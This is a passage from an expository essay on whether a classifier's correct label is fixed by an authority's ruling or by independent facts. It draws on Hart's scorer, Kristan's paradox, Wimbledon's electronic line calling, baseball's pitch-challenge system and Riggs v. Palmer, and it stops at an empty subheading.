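# Is a Correct Label the Authority's Verdict or an Independent Fact?

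## What it means for a label to be correct

A classifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that sorts cases into categories. The category it assigns to a case is a label, such as "malignant" or "civilian". To measure how good a classifier is, its developers run it on cases whose correct labels they believe they already have, and count how often its labels match those. The trusted labels form the reference standard, which machine-learning researchers more often call ground truth. In contested cases, developers tend to take the label from a designated authority, the person or body whose ruling counts officially, such as a court or a panel of hospital specialists. The ruling may make the label correct, or it may only report, with some chance of error, a fact that held before anyone ruled.

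A murder case from the north-west of England shows how the two readings can score the same label differently. Diane Sindall was killed after leaving work in Bebington in the summer of 1986, and in 1987 a jury found Peter Sullivan guilty of her murder. Suppose someone had run a classifier on the trial papers that year and it had returned the label "did not kill her". Two observers with the same papers, label and verdict could disagree about whether the label was correct. One marks it wrong because deciding such questions is the jury's job and the jury decided the other way, while the other marks it correct because they think the jury erred.

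On 13 May 2025 the Court of Appeal quashed Sullivan's conviction. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, the public body that looks into possible miscarriages of justice, had obtained a DNA profile from 1986 samples that did not match his, as the CCRC (2025) reported on the day of the ruling. The first observer now has to say either that the correct label changed that day, although the events of summer 1986 had not, or that his label was "guilty in the eyes of the law" all along. The second can leave her score as it was. The ruling did not determine who killed Sindall. Prosecutors told the court, as LBC (2025) reported, that the new evidence cast doubt on the "safety" of the conviction, and a court can find a conviction unsafe without finding the man innocent. The University of Exeter's case record, *Peter Sullivan*, does list affirmative evidence of innocence.

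### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is the share of cases in which a classifier and an authority give the same label. Accuracy is the share in which the classifier gives the correct label, whatever makes it correct. A developer who scores a classifier against an authority's rulings is measuring agreement. Calling the result accuracy assumes that the authority's labels are all correct. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) makes this point about labels that come from operating routines, rules of thumb or human indexers, arguing that a score against them may show consistency with the labelling process more than true predictive power. A classifier that reproduces the authority's mistakes agrees with the authority more often but is less accurate.

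Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a small example from a dataset that researchers have used for decades. Its compiler took descriptions of mushrooms from a field guide and labelled each one edible or poisonous. Mushrooms of "unknown edibility" were labelled poisonous, and the dataset doesn't record which ones they were. This is a sensible policy for people deciding what to eat, but if one of those mushrooms is harmless, a classifier that correctly labels it edible is marked wrong on the benchmark.

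Researchers use the term "ground truth" in different ways. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, found that some use it for the best available measure of an outside fact and others for whatever the labellers put down, while a further group rejects a single standard and treats disagreement among labellers as useful information. If ground truth is defined as the labellers' answers, agreement with those answers is the same as accuracy. That definition is a choice about what to measure, and it doesn't affect outside facts such as whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

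### What a conviction makes true

A constitutive verdict makes the label correct, so the authority cannot be wrong about it. An evidential verdict reports a fact that holds whether or not the authority recognises it. The same verdict can be constitutive for one label and evidential for another. The jury's verdict made Sullivan a convicted murderer from 1987 until 2025, and no laboratory result could have shown that he had not been convicted. But the verdict was only evidence that he had killed Sindall, and apparently it was misleading.

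In *How To Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin observed that a jury's finding can be correct or incorrect on the evidence even though, as an official act, it "makes a convicted felon". In a 1975 paper on the kinds of speech act, John Searle distinguished declarations from assertions. A declaration brings about the state of affairs it describes, as when an employer says "You're fired", while an assertion is meant to match one that already exists. A judge's "guilty" does both, so Searle called it a representative declaration. He argued that institutions need these declarations because a dispute about the facts has to end before a court can free or jail the prisoner.

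Searle's test is whether an authority can lie in making a ruling. A judge or jury can lie in giving a verdict, but a head of state cannot lie in declaring war. To lie in a ruling, an authority must believe that the facts are otherwise, so there must be facts for the ruling to misstate. If it makes sense to accuse an authority of ruling against what it knew, the ruling is at least partly evidence of an independent fact.

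English law treats a conviction as evidence of the act. Under section 11 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1968*, a civil court must take a convicted person to have committed the offence "unless the contrary is proved". Under section 12, a court presumes that a man is a child's father if an earlier court found that he was, but he may prove that he is not. Section 13 makes an exception for defamation. If a person who stands convicted of an offence sues for libel, the conviction is conclusive evidence that he committed it. If Sullivan had sued a newspaper in 2020 for calling him a murderer, he could not have argued that the jury was mistaken. After May 2025, the newspaper could no longer have relied on the conviction. Parliament would have had little reason to forbid that argument in one kind of lawsuit if verdicts could not be mistaken.

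Section 13 also shows the difference between finality and infallibility, which people often confuse. A ruling is final when it is not open to further official review, and infallible when it cannot be mistaken because nothing beyond the ruling could show it wrong. Sullivan's conviction came close to being final in practice. He applied to the CCRC in 2008, but forensic experts advised that further testing was very unlikely to produce a DNA profile, and the CCRC did not refer his case to the Court of Appeal. In 2021 the Court of Appeal refused him leave to appeal on other grounds. If he had stopped there, the verdict would have stood permanently without being any better founded.

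### Defining, deciding and changing a status

To say that an authority "decides who is a murderer" is ambiguous, because three separate powers hide in the phrase.

- The power to define a category settles what the label means. Legislatures and appeal courts hold it for murder, and a trial jury has to take the definition as it comes.
- The power to decide a case settles, officially, whether a particular person or thing falls under the definition. The jury holds this one.
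- The power to change a status alters someone's rights or standing. The conviction does this, and so does the sentence that follows.

Austin distinguished a verdict, which is a judgement that something is so, from a sentence, which is a decision that something is to be so. Assessing damages differs from awarding them in the same way. People perhaps confuse verdicts with sentences because the same court usually gives both, one soon after the other. The verdict behind a ten-year sentence can be true or false, but nobody would call the sentence itself true or false.

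Whoever defines a category can still misapply it, though people commonly make the mistake of assuming otherwise. A legislature that has defined murder could still convict the wrong man if it sat as a court. It could, however, write the verdict into the definition. If a statute bars "anyone convicted of murder" from a job, a person with that conviction fits the label whether or not they committed the murder. If the statute instead bars "anyone who has committed murder", the label depends on what the person did, and every court in the country might be wrong about that. The two statutes would exclude nearly the same people, but a classifier that is correct under one could be mistaken under the other.

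Datasets have the same ambiguity, often without anyone noticing. Högberg and colleagues cite a catalogue of new impact craters on Mars whose makers counted a crater as "fresh" only if they had one picture of the spot without it and a later picture with it. Some recent craters were therefore probably labelled "not fresh". Those labels are correct if "fresh" is shorthand for "we have both pictures", but the same labels are wrong for a later user who reads "fresh" in its ordinary sense.

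Redefining the categories can also change a score substantially. In another Mars project that Högberg and colleagues describe, a classifier scored 74% at distinguishing 14 types of terrain. The investigators then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader types, without correcting any mistaken labels, and trained a new classifier, which scored 92%. Broader categories leave fewer ways to go wrong, and which score matters depends on whether a team choosing a landing site needs all 14 distinctions.

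Högberg and colleagues conclude from examples like these that every ground truth is a human construction. This seems right about datasets, because people choose the instruments, the categories and the labellers. But it does not follow that the labellers' verdicts are what make a label correct. The paper itself cites evidence that radiologists disagree about the same image, and that one radiologist may read it differently on two days. If the growth in the image is either malignant or not, one of the conflicting readings must be wrong because it misdescribes the growth. In *Determinacy, Objectivity, and Authority* (1993), the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and Leiter answer a similar confusion about furniture. There would be no tables if people did not build them, but whether there is a table in the next room does not depend on what anyone believes.

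### The verdict given and the verdict that would be given

Most cases never reach an authority. If only an actual verdict can make a label correct, a case nobody has ruled on has no correct label yet, and a classifier's output on it is a forecast. One way to avoid this is to define the correct label as the one the authority would give if asked. That hypothetical verdict depends a good deal on which authority one imagines answering.

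The authority might be the real one, with its usual workload and habits. A developer can then predict its hypothetical verdicts and check a sample by asking it. But there may be no single verdict that the authority would give, as when a radiologist reads the same scan in two ways.

The authority that determines the correct label might instead be an idealised one. Coleman and Leiter develop this idea for law as modest objectivity, the view that a legal fact is what judges would find under ideal conditions. Their ideal judge knows all the relevant facts and authoritative legal sources, reasons without logical error and has no bias towards either party. The judge must also have empathy and imagination where the case calls for them, and enough social knowledge to see which differences between cases matter.

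Modest objectivity is one of four positions on their scale, which differ on who can be wrong. Whether an ice cream tastes good is up to the person eating it, who cannot be mistaken. Whether a coat is fashionable is up to the community, so one person can be mistaken but the majority cannot. An object's colour, they suggest, is whatever normal observers would see in good white light, so a whole community could get it wrong by looking under Day-Glo lamps. On the usual view of physical objects, even ideal observers might all be wrong. Coleman places legal facts with colour, so an entire generation of judges can misjudge the law. The article's example is the US Supreme Court in the era of *Plessy v. Ferguson*, its 1896 decision upholding racial segregation. Leiter puts legal facts nearer to fashion, fixed by what most judges take them to be.

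Nobody can consult an ideal judge, and Coleman and Leiter concede that a defender of the view still has to show how real courts come near the ideal. Appealing to an ideal verdict also explains very little about what makes a label correct when the label concerns a plain past event. A jury with complete information about 1986 would correctly identify who killed Diane Sindall, but the killing would explain the verdict, not the other way round. An ideal verdict could plausibly make a label correct only where judgement is part of the category, as in Coleman and Leiter's example of whether a failure to inspect something amounts to negligence.

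### Two meanings of "realism"

Writers on these questions use "realism" in two nearly opposite senses, as Coleman and Leiter warn in their footnote 99. Metaphysical realism is the view that the facts in some domain do not depend on what anyone believes about them. Legal Realism is a school of thought about courts whose members, according to Coleman and Leiter, "sometimes seem to believe" that legal facts are what judges determine them to be. A metaphysical realist about legal facts therefore holds that every judge might be wrong about them, which a strong legal realist denies because there is nothing for the judges to be wrong about. Someone can still be a metaphysical realist about who killed Sindall and a legal realist about what a statute requires.

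Four theories differ on what makes a statement of law correct. Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as enactments and official practice, and not necessarily on moral merit. Under Ronald Dworkin's interpretivism, the law is what follows from the principles that best fit and justify past legal practice. Legal realists focus on what courts actually do, and the strongest form of their view equates the law with it. Under metaphysical realism about law, which Michael Moore defends, a legal question can have a right answer that no judge has yet found.

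## Line calls in tennis and strikes in baseball: final rulings on a measurable fact

Sport offers the simplest example of a final ruling on an independent fact. In tennis, a ball is good if it touches the line, and an official's call doesn't change where it landed. People who disagree about whether legal questions have right answers mostly agree on this. But a match can't wait until everyone agrees where the ball landed, so someone has to make the final ruling, and whoever makes it will sometimes be wrong.

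### Hart's scorer

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart begins with a game that has a scoring rule but no official scorer. The players keep score themselves, applying the rule as honestly as they can. They usually agree, and they tolerate occasional disputes. A player who says "that's three runs" is applying the rule to what happened on the field, not predicting what anyone else will say.

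Once the players appoint a scorer and treat his rulings as final, their own counts no longer affect the result. Hart grants that in this sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as best he can. The players still apply that rule when they keep count themselves, though without his authority.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. He thinks people might even enjoy it if the scorer chose with some regularity. A player who states the score can only be guessing what the scorer will announce. The scorer cannot make a mistake, because there is nothing for him to get right or wrong.

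An ordinary scorer may make a mistake, be drunk or cheat, and so record a run when the batsman never moved. The players can add an appeal to a higher official, but appeals have to stop somewhere, and whoever hears the last one can go wrong in the same ways. His ruling is final because the players agreed to stop there, but it can still be wrong. The scoring rule has a core of settled meaning that he isn't free to ignore, even if he has to use his own judgement where the meaning is uncertain.

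On 2 June 2010, the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base, when the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe at first. Replays showed that the runner was out. Joyce admitted the mistake and apologised after the game, but the commissioner declined to reverse the call, and the record still shows a hit. In a game of umpire's discretion, where a runner is safe whenever the umpire says so, Joyce would have had no mistake to apologise for.

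Suppose a program had watched the replay and returned the label "out". The label would be correct as an unofficial application of the rule, though wrong as a prediction of the official call. A developer who marked it wrong because of Joyce's call, and reported the result as accuracy, would be treating baseball as a game of umpire's discretion.

Hart adds that a game survives isolated bad rulings, even though they count as much as good ones. But if the scorer ignores the rule often enough and the players accept this, they are no longer playing cricket or baseball.

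### From the scorer to the supreme court

Hart created the example to answer the slogan "the law is what the courts say it is". A supreme court has the last word, and saying that it was wrong changes nobody's rights or duties, so insisting that the court is final but not infallible can seem pedantic.

Hart answers that a constitution could provide that the law is whatever the supreme court thinks fit, but the Constitution of the United States does not. Its judges, like a scorer taking up his post, find standards already in place and treat themselves as bound by them. Those standards would disappear if most judges stopped following them, but it doesn't follow that the judges who maintain a standard created it. Hart notes that a legislature that passes a statute to undo a decision concedes that the decision was valid, but not that it was correct.

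Part of the slogan's appeal probably comes from the word "discretion". Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, describes three senses that Ronald Dworkin distinguished. An official may have discretion because the job calls for judgement, because no other official can reverse the decision, or because the relevant authority has set no standard that controls it. Even in the last, "strong" sense, the official is expected to be rational and fair. A tennis umpire whose calls nobody can review has discretion in the second sense, but the rules of tennis still set the standard for her calls. Under scorer's discretion, the only scoring rule is the scorer's own choice, and Shiner reads Hart as holding that judges have less discretion than that.

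The analogy is weaker for precedent, as Hart admits. A scorer's mistake affects one match, but a court's ruling can bind later courts. If a supreme court misreads a statute this year, its reading may be the law by next year, whereas Joyce's call did not change the meaning of "safe". Bisogni (2015), who addresses the same problem of finality and infallibility, argues that Hart took too declarative a view of how judges apply the law. That seems a fair criticism about how rulings affect later cases, but a rule that a court creates by misreading a statute is no evidence that the court read the statute correctly.

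Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court gave a witty version of the slogan in *Brown v. Allen* (1953). The justices, he wrote, are not final because they are infallible, but "infallible only because we are final". Taken literally, this means that finality creates infallibility, which is the inference Hart rejects. Jackson almost certainly didn't mean it literally. Just before the remark, he wrote that if there were a "super-Supreme Court", it would reverse a substantial proportion of the Court's reversals of state courts. He was describing a court that can get cases wrong even though nobody can correct it.

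In *The (Non)Finality of Supreme Court Opinions*, Lazarus quotes Jackson and shows that the Court's opinions are not final when announced. Each first appears with a notice asking readers to report typographical and other formal errors, and when Lazarus wrote, the official text followed about five years later. Some revisions go well beyond spelling. Chief Justice Taney added roughly eighteen pages to his opinion in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* after announcing the ruling. Because the ruling takes effect immediately, these revisions are evidence about the Court's reasons more than its results, but the request for corrections shows that the Court does not believe itself infallible.

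### Kristan's paradox

The legal theorist Andrej Kristan thinks that Hart's position contradicts itself. Kristan (2016), in *V kakšnem smislu so dokončne sodne odločbe lahko pravno zmotne* (roughly, "In what sense final court decisions can be legally mistaken"), starts from two premises:

- A court has given a final decision that is legally mistaken.
- In the existing legal order, it is legally correct to carry out final decisions.

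Together they seem to imply that it is legally correct to do what is legally incorrect. Kristan compares this with Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves. If he shaves himself, he doesn't, and if he doesn't, he does, so no such barber can exist. Kristan concludes that a legally mistaken final decision cannot exist either.

Kristan considers several ways out. The first is to deny that carrying out final decisions is legally correct, but then the theory would apply only to primitive legal orders that have no final decisions to be mistaken. The second is to say that the rule the court broke binds officials, while the duty to carry out the decision binds private individuals. Kristan answers that officials have to carry out final decisions too. The third is to say that the decision is incorrect under every rule except the one requiring compliance.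 He replies that it is then correct once all the rules are counted.

Lawyers might prefer to treat the problem as an ordinary conflict between two rules. Kristan argues that the rule requiring compliance has constitutional rank because it follows from the rule of law, and so it overrides any lower rule that the court broke. If the broken rule is also constitutional, only the courts can resolve the conflict, and they do so by a final decision, so the final decision prevails in both cases. In an English paper, *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, he also claims to find a misstep in the reasoning that led Hart to separate finality from infallibility.

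Kristan (2018) still has to explain what lawyers are doing when they call a final decision wrong. *Another way to meet Hart's challenge* proposes that adjudication depends on the presupposition that judicial decisions purport to agree with the authoritative legal sources. On this view, a critic of a final decision challenges that presupposition rather than proving a legal error. This account leaves room for criticism but makes it hard to say when the criticism succeeds. If the sources are clear, a decision either agrees with them or doesn't, and a decision that doesn't is what most people mean by a mistaken one.

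The better reply to the paradox is that there can be a duty to comply with a false ruling. Suppose a statute gives lenders six years to sue. Ben sues Ann after seven, but the final court misreads the statute, falsely states that he sued in time, and orders her to pay him £1,000. Ann must still pay, and the bailiff must collect if she refuses. "Incorrect" describes the court's reading of the statute and "correct" describes the payment, so the two labels don't contradict each other.

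This reply distinguishes between acts, not people, so it is consistent with Kristan's point that officials must also comply. The same judge could have had a duty to decide for Ann on Monday and a duty to enforce the order against her on Friday. The two rules also do not conflict in the way he supposes, because one governs what the court should decide and the other governs what everybody should do once it has decided.

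*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), written well before Kristan's paper, draws a similar division using speech act theory. Searle had said that a verdict both asserts something and brings it about. The legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter objected that a judge's false "guilty" would then make itself true. *Final But Not Infallible* argues in reply that a ruling belongs to two discussions at once. In the dispute between the parties, it ends the matter and creates the official status of guilt, which lasts until somebody with the power to cancel it does so. In the discussion between the judge and anyone who doubts the ruling, it is a claim that the judge has to defend with reasons, and it is false if the person is not guilty under the law.

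Kristan is right about one kind of label. After the judgment, Ann is liable to pay because the court said so. In a dataset of court cases, the final ruling makes the entry under "defendant must pay" correct, but it is only evidence for the entry under "claim brought in time", and in Ann's case that evidence is misleading.

### A better view and the power to settle

In 2010 the sociologist Harry Collins drew a related distinction between two advantages that match officials traditionally had. The first was "epistemological privilege", which meant that officials could usually tell better than a spectator what had happened, because they stood close to the play and knew the rules. Stauff (2022) takes up this phrase in discussing video refereeing in football. The second was ontological authority, the power to settle what counted, whatever anybody else had seen.

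Television removed much of officials' advantage in seeing the play, but officials kept the power to rule on it. In *This is not a penalty!*, Collins (2020) recalls arguing, with co-authors, that slow-motion replays had shown viewers some striking injustices, and that these added up to significant differences in where teams finished in the Premier League. They wanted officials to have the replays too. An official's ruling, used as a label, is good evidence of what happened only so far as the official could see it. If viewers can see better, the ruling becomes worse evidence, though it remains just as official.

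"Ontological" is a strong word for this power because it suggests that the umpire makes the facts. An essay on baseball carried by New Hampshire Public Radio describes two views among fans. Some see the umpire as an instrument for detecting facts that don't depend on him, such as whether a ball was fair or foul. Others see umpires as a special class of player, so replacing them with devices makes no more sense than replacing the batters. The second view explains why some fans would miss umpires, but it doesn't imply that umpires are infallible, since players make errors too.

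Collins also calls exact accuracy in refereeing illusory, and the claim has some merit at very small scales. A line at Wimbledon is paint on grass, and a tennis ball is covered in felt. If the gap between them is narrower than a blade of grass, there may be no exact fact about whether they touched. A ruling could then make the label correct, since nothing else would, but most disputed calls are not that close.

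### The uncalled ball at Wimbledon

Wimbledon replaced its line judges with a live electronic system in 2025. The ATP Tour said the system would make the "out" and "fault" calls on all main-draw and qualifying courts. On 6 July, in a fourth-round match on Centre Court, a shot by Sonay Kartal landed clearly past the baseline and the system made no call. Associated Press (2025) reported that someone had switched it off by mistake.

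Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, had game point at 4–4 in the first set and stopped playing. According to Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, the umpire, Nico Helwerth, also saw the ball land out, but he ordered the players to replay the point. Wimbledon had also scrapped its old replay reviews, so there was no procedure for checking a recording. Kartal won the game. In the Associated Press account, Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth, "You took the game away from me," but she won the match 7–6, 6–4.

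Under the rules of tennis, whether a shot is in or out depends on where the ball landed, so the shot was out. Under a separate procedure, the chair umpire makes the call if the electronic system fails to, and the players replay the point if the umpire can't tell. If Gulf News is right that Helwerth saw the ball land out, he had the authority to award the point but didn't.

A replayed point leaves no official ruling on the shot. A classifier that labeled the video "out" would be correct, but the official record would contain no label to compare it with. A developer working from the system's calls might wrongly record the shot as "in", because the system stays silent when a ball is good. The club found that the system had been off on one side of the court for a whole game and had missed three calls, two of which Helwerth made himself without knowing why it was silent. Unless someone noted the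 fault, all three balls could enter a dataset as good.

Sky Sports reported that the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, apologised to both players and changed the system. Operators can no longer turn off the ball-tracking by hand, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon changes line-calling system after embarrassing blunder*. The club plainly thought that a ball could be out even if its system had failed to call it out.

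A working system can also be wrong, though less visibly. In *You cannot be serious!* (2008), Collins and Evans warned that Hawk-Eye, Wimbledon's ball-tracking system, could lead viewers to overestimate what such devices can resolve, because its virtual reconstructions did not make measurement errors obvious. If a tracker is typically off by 3 millimetres and puts a ball 1 millimetre out, the ball may well have touched the line, but the official call is "out".

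Cricket uses a tracker to measure the ball's path but leaves close calls to the umpire. When the tracker's estimate for a leg-before-wicket decision falls within a set margin, the umpire's original decision stands, so two nearly identical tracks can lead to "out" in one case and "not out" in the other. Wimbledon, by contrast, uses its tracker both to take the measurement and to make the final ruling. The tracker's authority comes from the tournament's rules, so the club could remove it without changing how the tracker measures.

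### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball adopted a mixed arrangement for the 2026 season. The home-plate umpire still calls a ball or a strike on each pitch the batter lets go by. The batter, pitcher or catcher may immediately challenge the call, and the tracking system's answer then replaces the umpire's. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. When the league tested the system in 2025 spring training, teams won 617 of 1,182 challenges, or 52%.

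Players mostly challenge pitches that they think the umpire missed, so a success rate of about half for challenges doesn't mean that umpires get half of all their calls wrong. Suppose an umpire calls 150 pitches in a game and 10 of those calls differ from the tracker's. The players challenge four and win two, so eight calls that differ from the tracker's still stand. A classifier that matched the tracker on every pitch would match the official record on 142 of the 150, or about 95%, and the other eight would look like errors.

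The league also gave the tracker a different strike zone from the traditional one, so the tracker's answers are not simply the facts that umpires try to match with their calls. The traditional zone is a solid shape above home plate, running from the hollow below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through any part of that zone. The tracker checks a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

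A sharply dropping curveball can clip the front of the solid zone, which makes it a strike under the traditional definition, and then pass below the tracker's rectangle, which makes it a ball under the tracker's definition. The results differ because the league, which has the power to define a strike, chose a zone for the tracker that is easier to measure, not because of a tracking error. The official label depends on what the umpire called, whether anyone challenged it and whether the team had a challenge left. Better cameras would measure the curveball's path more exactly, but the league would still have to choose which zone to apply.

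## Riggs v. Palmer: what theories of law say about a hard case

The judges in *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 inheritance case from New York, agreed about what had happened but disagreed about what the law required. A recording could not have settled their disagreement, as it could in a typical tennis dispute, where the player and umpire agree about the rule but not about where the ball landed. This makes it much harder to say what a mistaken ruling in *Riggs* would have been wrong about.

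In April 1882 Francis Palmer, a 65-year-old farmer in St. Lawrence County, drank from a bottle of rum that contained strychnine, and died. Suspicion soon fell on his grandson Elmer, who was sixteen and the chief beneficiary of his will (Meyer 2024, *The Great Murdering-Heir Case*). A jury convicted Elmer of second-degree murder that November. His two aunts, who had only small legacies under the will, sued to stop him from taking the farm.

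New York's statutes on wills had no clause that barred a murderer from inheriting from his victim. A court-appointed referee and three judges of the New York Supreme Court, a lower court despite its name, ruled for Elmer. In 1889 the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed them by five votes to two.

Suppose a classifier reads wills and case files and labels each claimant "entitled to inherit" or "not entitled". If it labeled Elmer "entitled", the label would match the 1887 ruling and conflict with the 1889 ruling, although the will, the statute and the murder had not changed. To judge whether the label was correct, we need a theory of law that explains whether there was a correct label before the Court of Appeals ruled, what the ruling changed, and whether the court could have been wrong.

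### The majority and the dissent

Earl, writing for the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer*, conceded that the statutes, read literally, "give this property to the murderer", but he argued that judges should read a statute in light of what its makers intended. His test, borrowed from an old legal digest, was to imagine asking the lawmaker whether he meant to cover the case, and to answer as an upright and reasonable man would. He gave the example of a law in Bologna that punished anyone who drew blood in the streets but did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein there. Elmer had killed his grandfather to stop him from changing the will, and Earl thought it inconceivable that any legislator meant to reward that.

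Earl also relied on the maxims of the common law, which judges had built up case by case. Under these maxims, nobody may profit from his own fraud or acquire property by his own crime. The US Supreme Court had recently held that a man who insured someone's life and then murdered him could not collect the money. Earl thought the maxims governed statutes as well as contracts, so the legislature did not need to repeat them in its law of wills.

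He therefore denied that the law had a gap. He wrote that the case was not a "casus omissus", a case the lawmakers had failed to provide for, and that the referee had made an error of law. European civil codes expressly barred murderers from inheriting, he pointed out, and New York's lawmakers knew those codes but had not copied the rule. He inferred that they thought the maxims sufficient. The inference is weak, since they might just as well have decided against having such a rule.

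Judge Gray dissented, and the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer* quotes him at length. He would have liked to follow his conscience, but he thought the legislature's rules did not allow it. They prescribed exactly how a person may make, alter or revoke a will, and a murder by the beneficiary was not one of the ways to revoke it. He argued that cancelling the gift would mean writing a new will for Francis Palmer and might give his estate to people he would not have chosen. It would also add to the punishment that the criminal court had already fixed.

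Earl answered that the ruling took no property from Elmer and only stopped him from acquiring any. The court did not quite keep to this distinction in its order, which stated that Elmer was "deprived of any interest in the estate" because of his crime and that his aunts were "the true owners".

The judges whom the Court of Appeals reversed had been just as sure that the law had an answer. In *Preston v. Palmer*, the New York Supreme Court's 1887 ruling for Elmer, they suggested that the case might prompt the legislature to disqualify killers. But the legislature had not done so, and the judges wrote that "we cannot declare it". The judges in both courts wrote as if Elmer was already entitled, or already not entitled, when the case arrived. Theories of law differ on whether that was literally true.

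### Holmes: the law as a forecast

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, gave the best-known statement of the view that law is a prediction of what courts will do. He asks his audience to look at law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for morality but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. Such a man wants to know what the courts will do and has no interest in axioms and deductions. For Holmes, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer if he does or fails to do a certain thing.

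On this view, "Elmer is entitled" means roughly that the courts will let him have the farm. Whether that was true in 1888 can be judged in two ways. If it depends on what the Court of Appeals went on to do, Elmer was not entitled, though nobody could have known it yet. If it depends on the best forecast available at the time, he probably was, since every court so far had agreed with him. Holmes says the bad man wants to know what courts are "likely to do in fact", which suggests the best forecast. Either way, the highest court cannot be wrong about the law, and an unexpected ruling only means that someone predicted wrongly.

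The standard objection to Holmes's formula is that it doesn't help a judge decide a case. Earl had to decide whether Elmer was entitled to inherit, and the formula would have him predict what the Court of Appeals was about to do, which depended partly on his own vote. He could make his prediction about himself correct by voting either way, as long as he voted as predicted, so the prediction would give him no reason to vote for or against Elmer. He could try predicting his six colleagues' votes instead, but if all seven judges did this, none of them would have anything to base a prediction on.

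Holmes's theory works well enough for lower courts, as a defender could point out. The referee could have predicted what the Court of Appeals would do on appeal and ruled accordingly. But the difficulty remains for the Court of Appeals, which had no higher court whose ruling it could predict.

A better reply is that Holmes was not writing for judges. His opening paragraph is about why people pay lawyers, and Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, notes that the bad man is the only client who appears in the lecture. Luban also argues that Holmes overstated his conclusions because he liked radical rhetoric, and that later generations read standard realist and positivist ideas into his work. If the lecture is advice about what lawyers should study, it is not a serious problem that a judge can't use it to decide a case.

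Holmes also wrote that "you can give any conclusion a logical form", and that a judgement about the worth of competing policies, often an unconscious one, lies behind that form. On this view, Earl would have weighed the harm of letting murderers inherit against the harm of making wills less certain, while lawyers outside the court tried to predict how he would weigh them.

This makes the theory coherent but also exposes a gap in it. A judge who weighs policies can weigh them badly, and a theory that identifies the law with forecasts of her ruling cannot account for that mistake. The theory defines the right label for a classifier built to advise Elmer in 1888 about his chances, but not for one meant to help Earl decide the case.

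It does not extend to plain facts either. Luban quotes Holmes's remark that he had not found juries "specially inspired for the discovery of truth". The remark makes sense only if there is a truth that a jury can miss, such as who put the strychnine in the rum.

### Hart and Raz: where the law runs out

Hart thought Holmes's view described only some cases. A general word in a rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of cases that the meaning neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a family car, but may or may not cover a toy car with a motor. In the core, a correct label exists before any court rules, and even the highest court can get it wrong. In the penumbra, existing law does not settle the label, so the court has to make some law to decide.

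Hart did not think this left judges free to do as they liked. In November 1956 he gave a talk on discretion to Harvard law professors, which he then wrote up as an essay. Scholars thought the essay was lost until Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* described surviving copies. Hart argued that every legal system leaves some cases open, because lawmakers know too little about the future and don't fully understand their own aims. A judge in such a case should choose for reasons she can defend. Hart placed this discretion between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule. A ruling in the penumbra can therefore be badly reasoned, but it cannot misstate the law, because there was no law on the point.

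*Riggs* is an awkward example of a penumbra, because the will was valid, Elmer was the person it named, and Earl admitted that the words of the statute covered him. If those words had been the only law, the majority would have decided a core case wrongly. It was unclear whether a common-law maxim could defeat a statute whose words were clear. Hart discussed the case in the posthumous postscript to *The Concept of Law* and treated it as an example of a principle defeating a rule. On his theory, whether Elmer had a correct label in 1888 depends on whether New York's judges had a settled practice about which of the two prevails.

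Eleven people ruled on Elmer's claim, and six ruled for him: the referee, the three judges of the lower court and the two dissenters. This split suggests that practice was unsettled, in which case the Court of Appeals made new law. Meyer thinks that practice was clearer than the split implies, and that it favoured Elmer. For about thirty years, most state courts that faced a murdering heir rejected *Riggs*, as did the leading legal scholars. If Meyer is right, a follower of Hart should say that New York's highest court got the law wrong in 1889.

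Joseph Raz, Hart's student and a stricter positivist, held that the law contains only what people can identify without moral argument from sources such as statutes, precedents and customs. He argued that people use an authority to settle what they would otherwise have to argue about, so they must be able to tell what it has decided without having that argument. If a statute gave property to the person named in a will "unless this would be unjust", nobody could tell who owned the Palmer farm without deciding what justice requires.

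Raz accepted that judges use moral reasons, and often should. As Coleman and Leiter explain, positivists such as Raz deny that a reason becomes part of the law just because a judge may properly rely on it. For Elmer, the result depends on what the sources were:

- If the wills statute was the only relevant source, the law had not run out. Elmer was entitled, and the majority changed the law.
- If precedents had already made the maxim part of New York law without settling whether it overrode statutes, the sources conflicted, and there was no correct label until the court supplied one.
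- If precedents had already placed the maxim above statutes, Elmer lost any claim when he killed his grandfather, and the majority reported this correctly.

Earl tried to show that precedent supported him. He cited the insurance case and courts that had set aside wills obtained by fraud. But he declined to follow the closest case he mentions, in which a North Carolina court had let a widow keep her share of her husband's estate after she was convicted as an accessory to his murder.

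Any theory on which the law can fail to settle a case faces an obvious objection. If the legal reasons on each side were equally good, Elmer could ask why the state should use force against him and not against his aunts. Coleman and Leiter reply that the aunts could have asked the same question if they had lost. Courts have to end disputes, so one side has to lose, and when the legal reasons are tied, a judge may have authority to decide on other good reasons. This seems a sufficient answer to Elmer. It justifies giving a ruling, but it doesn't show that the court was reporting something already true.

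### Inclusive positivism and Himma's objection

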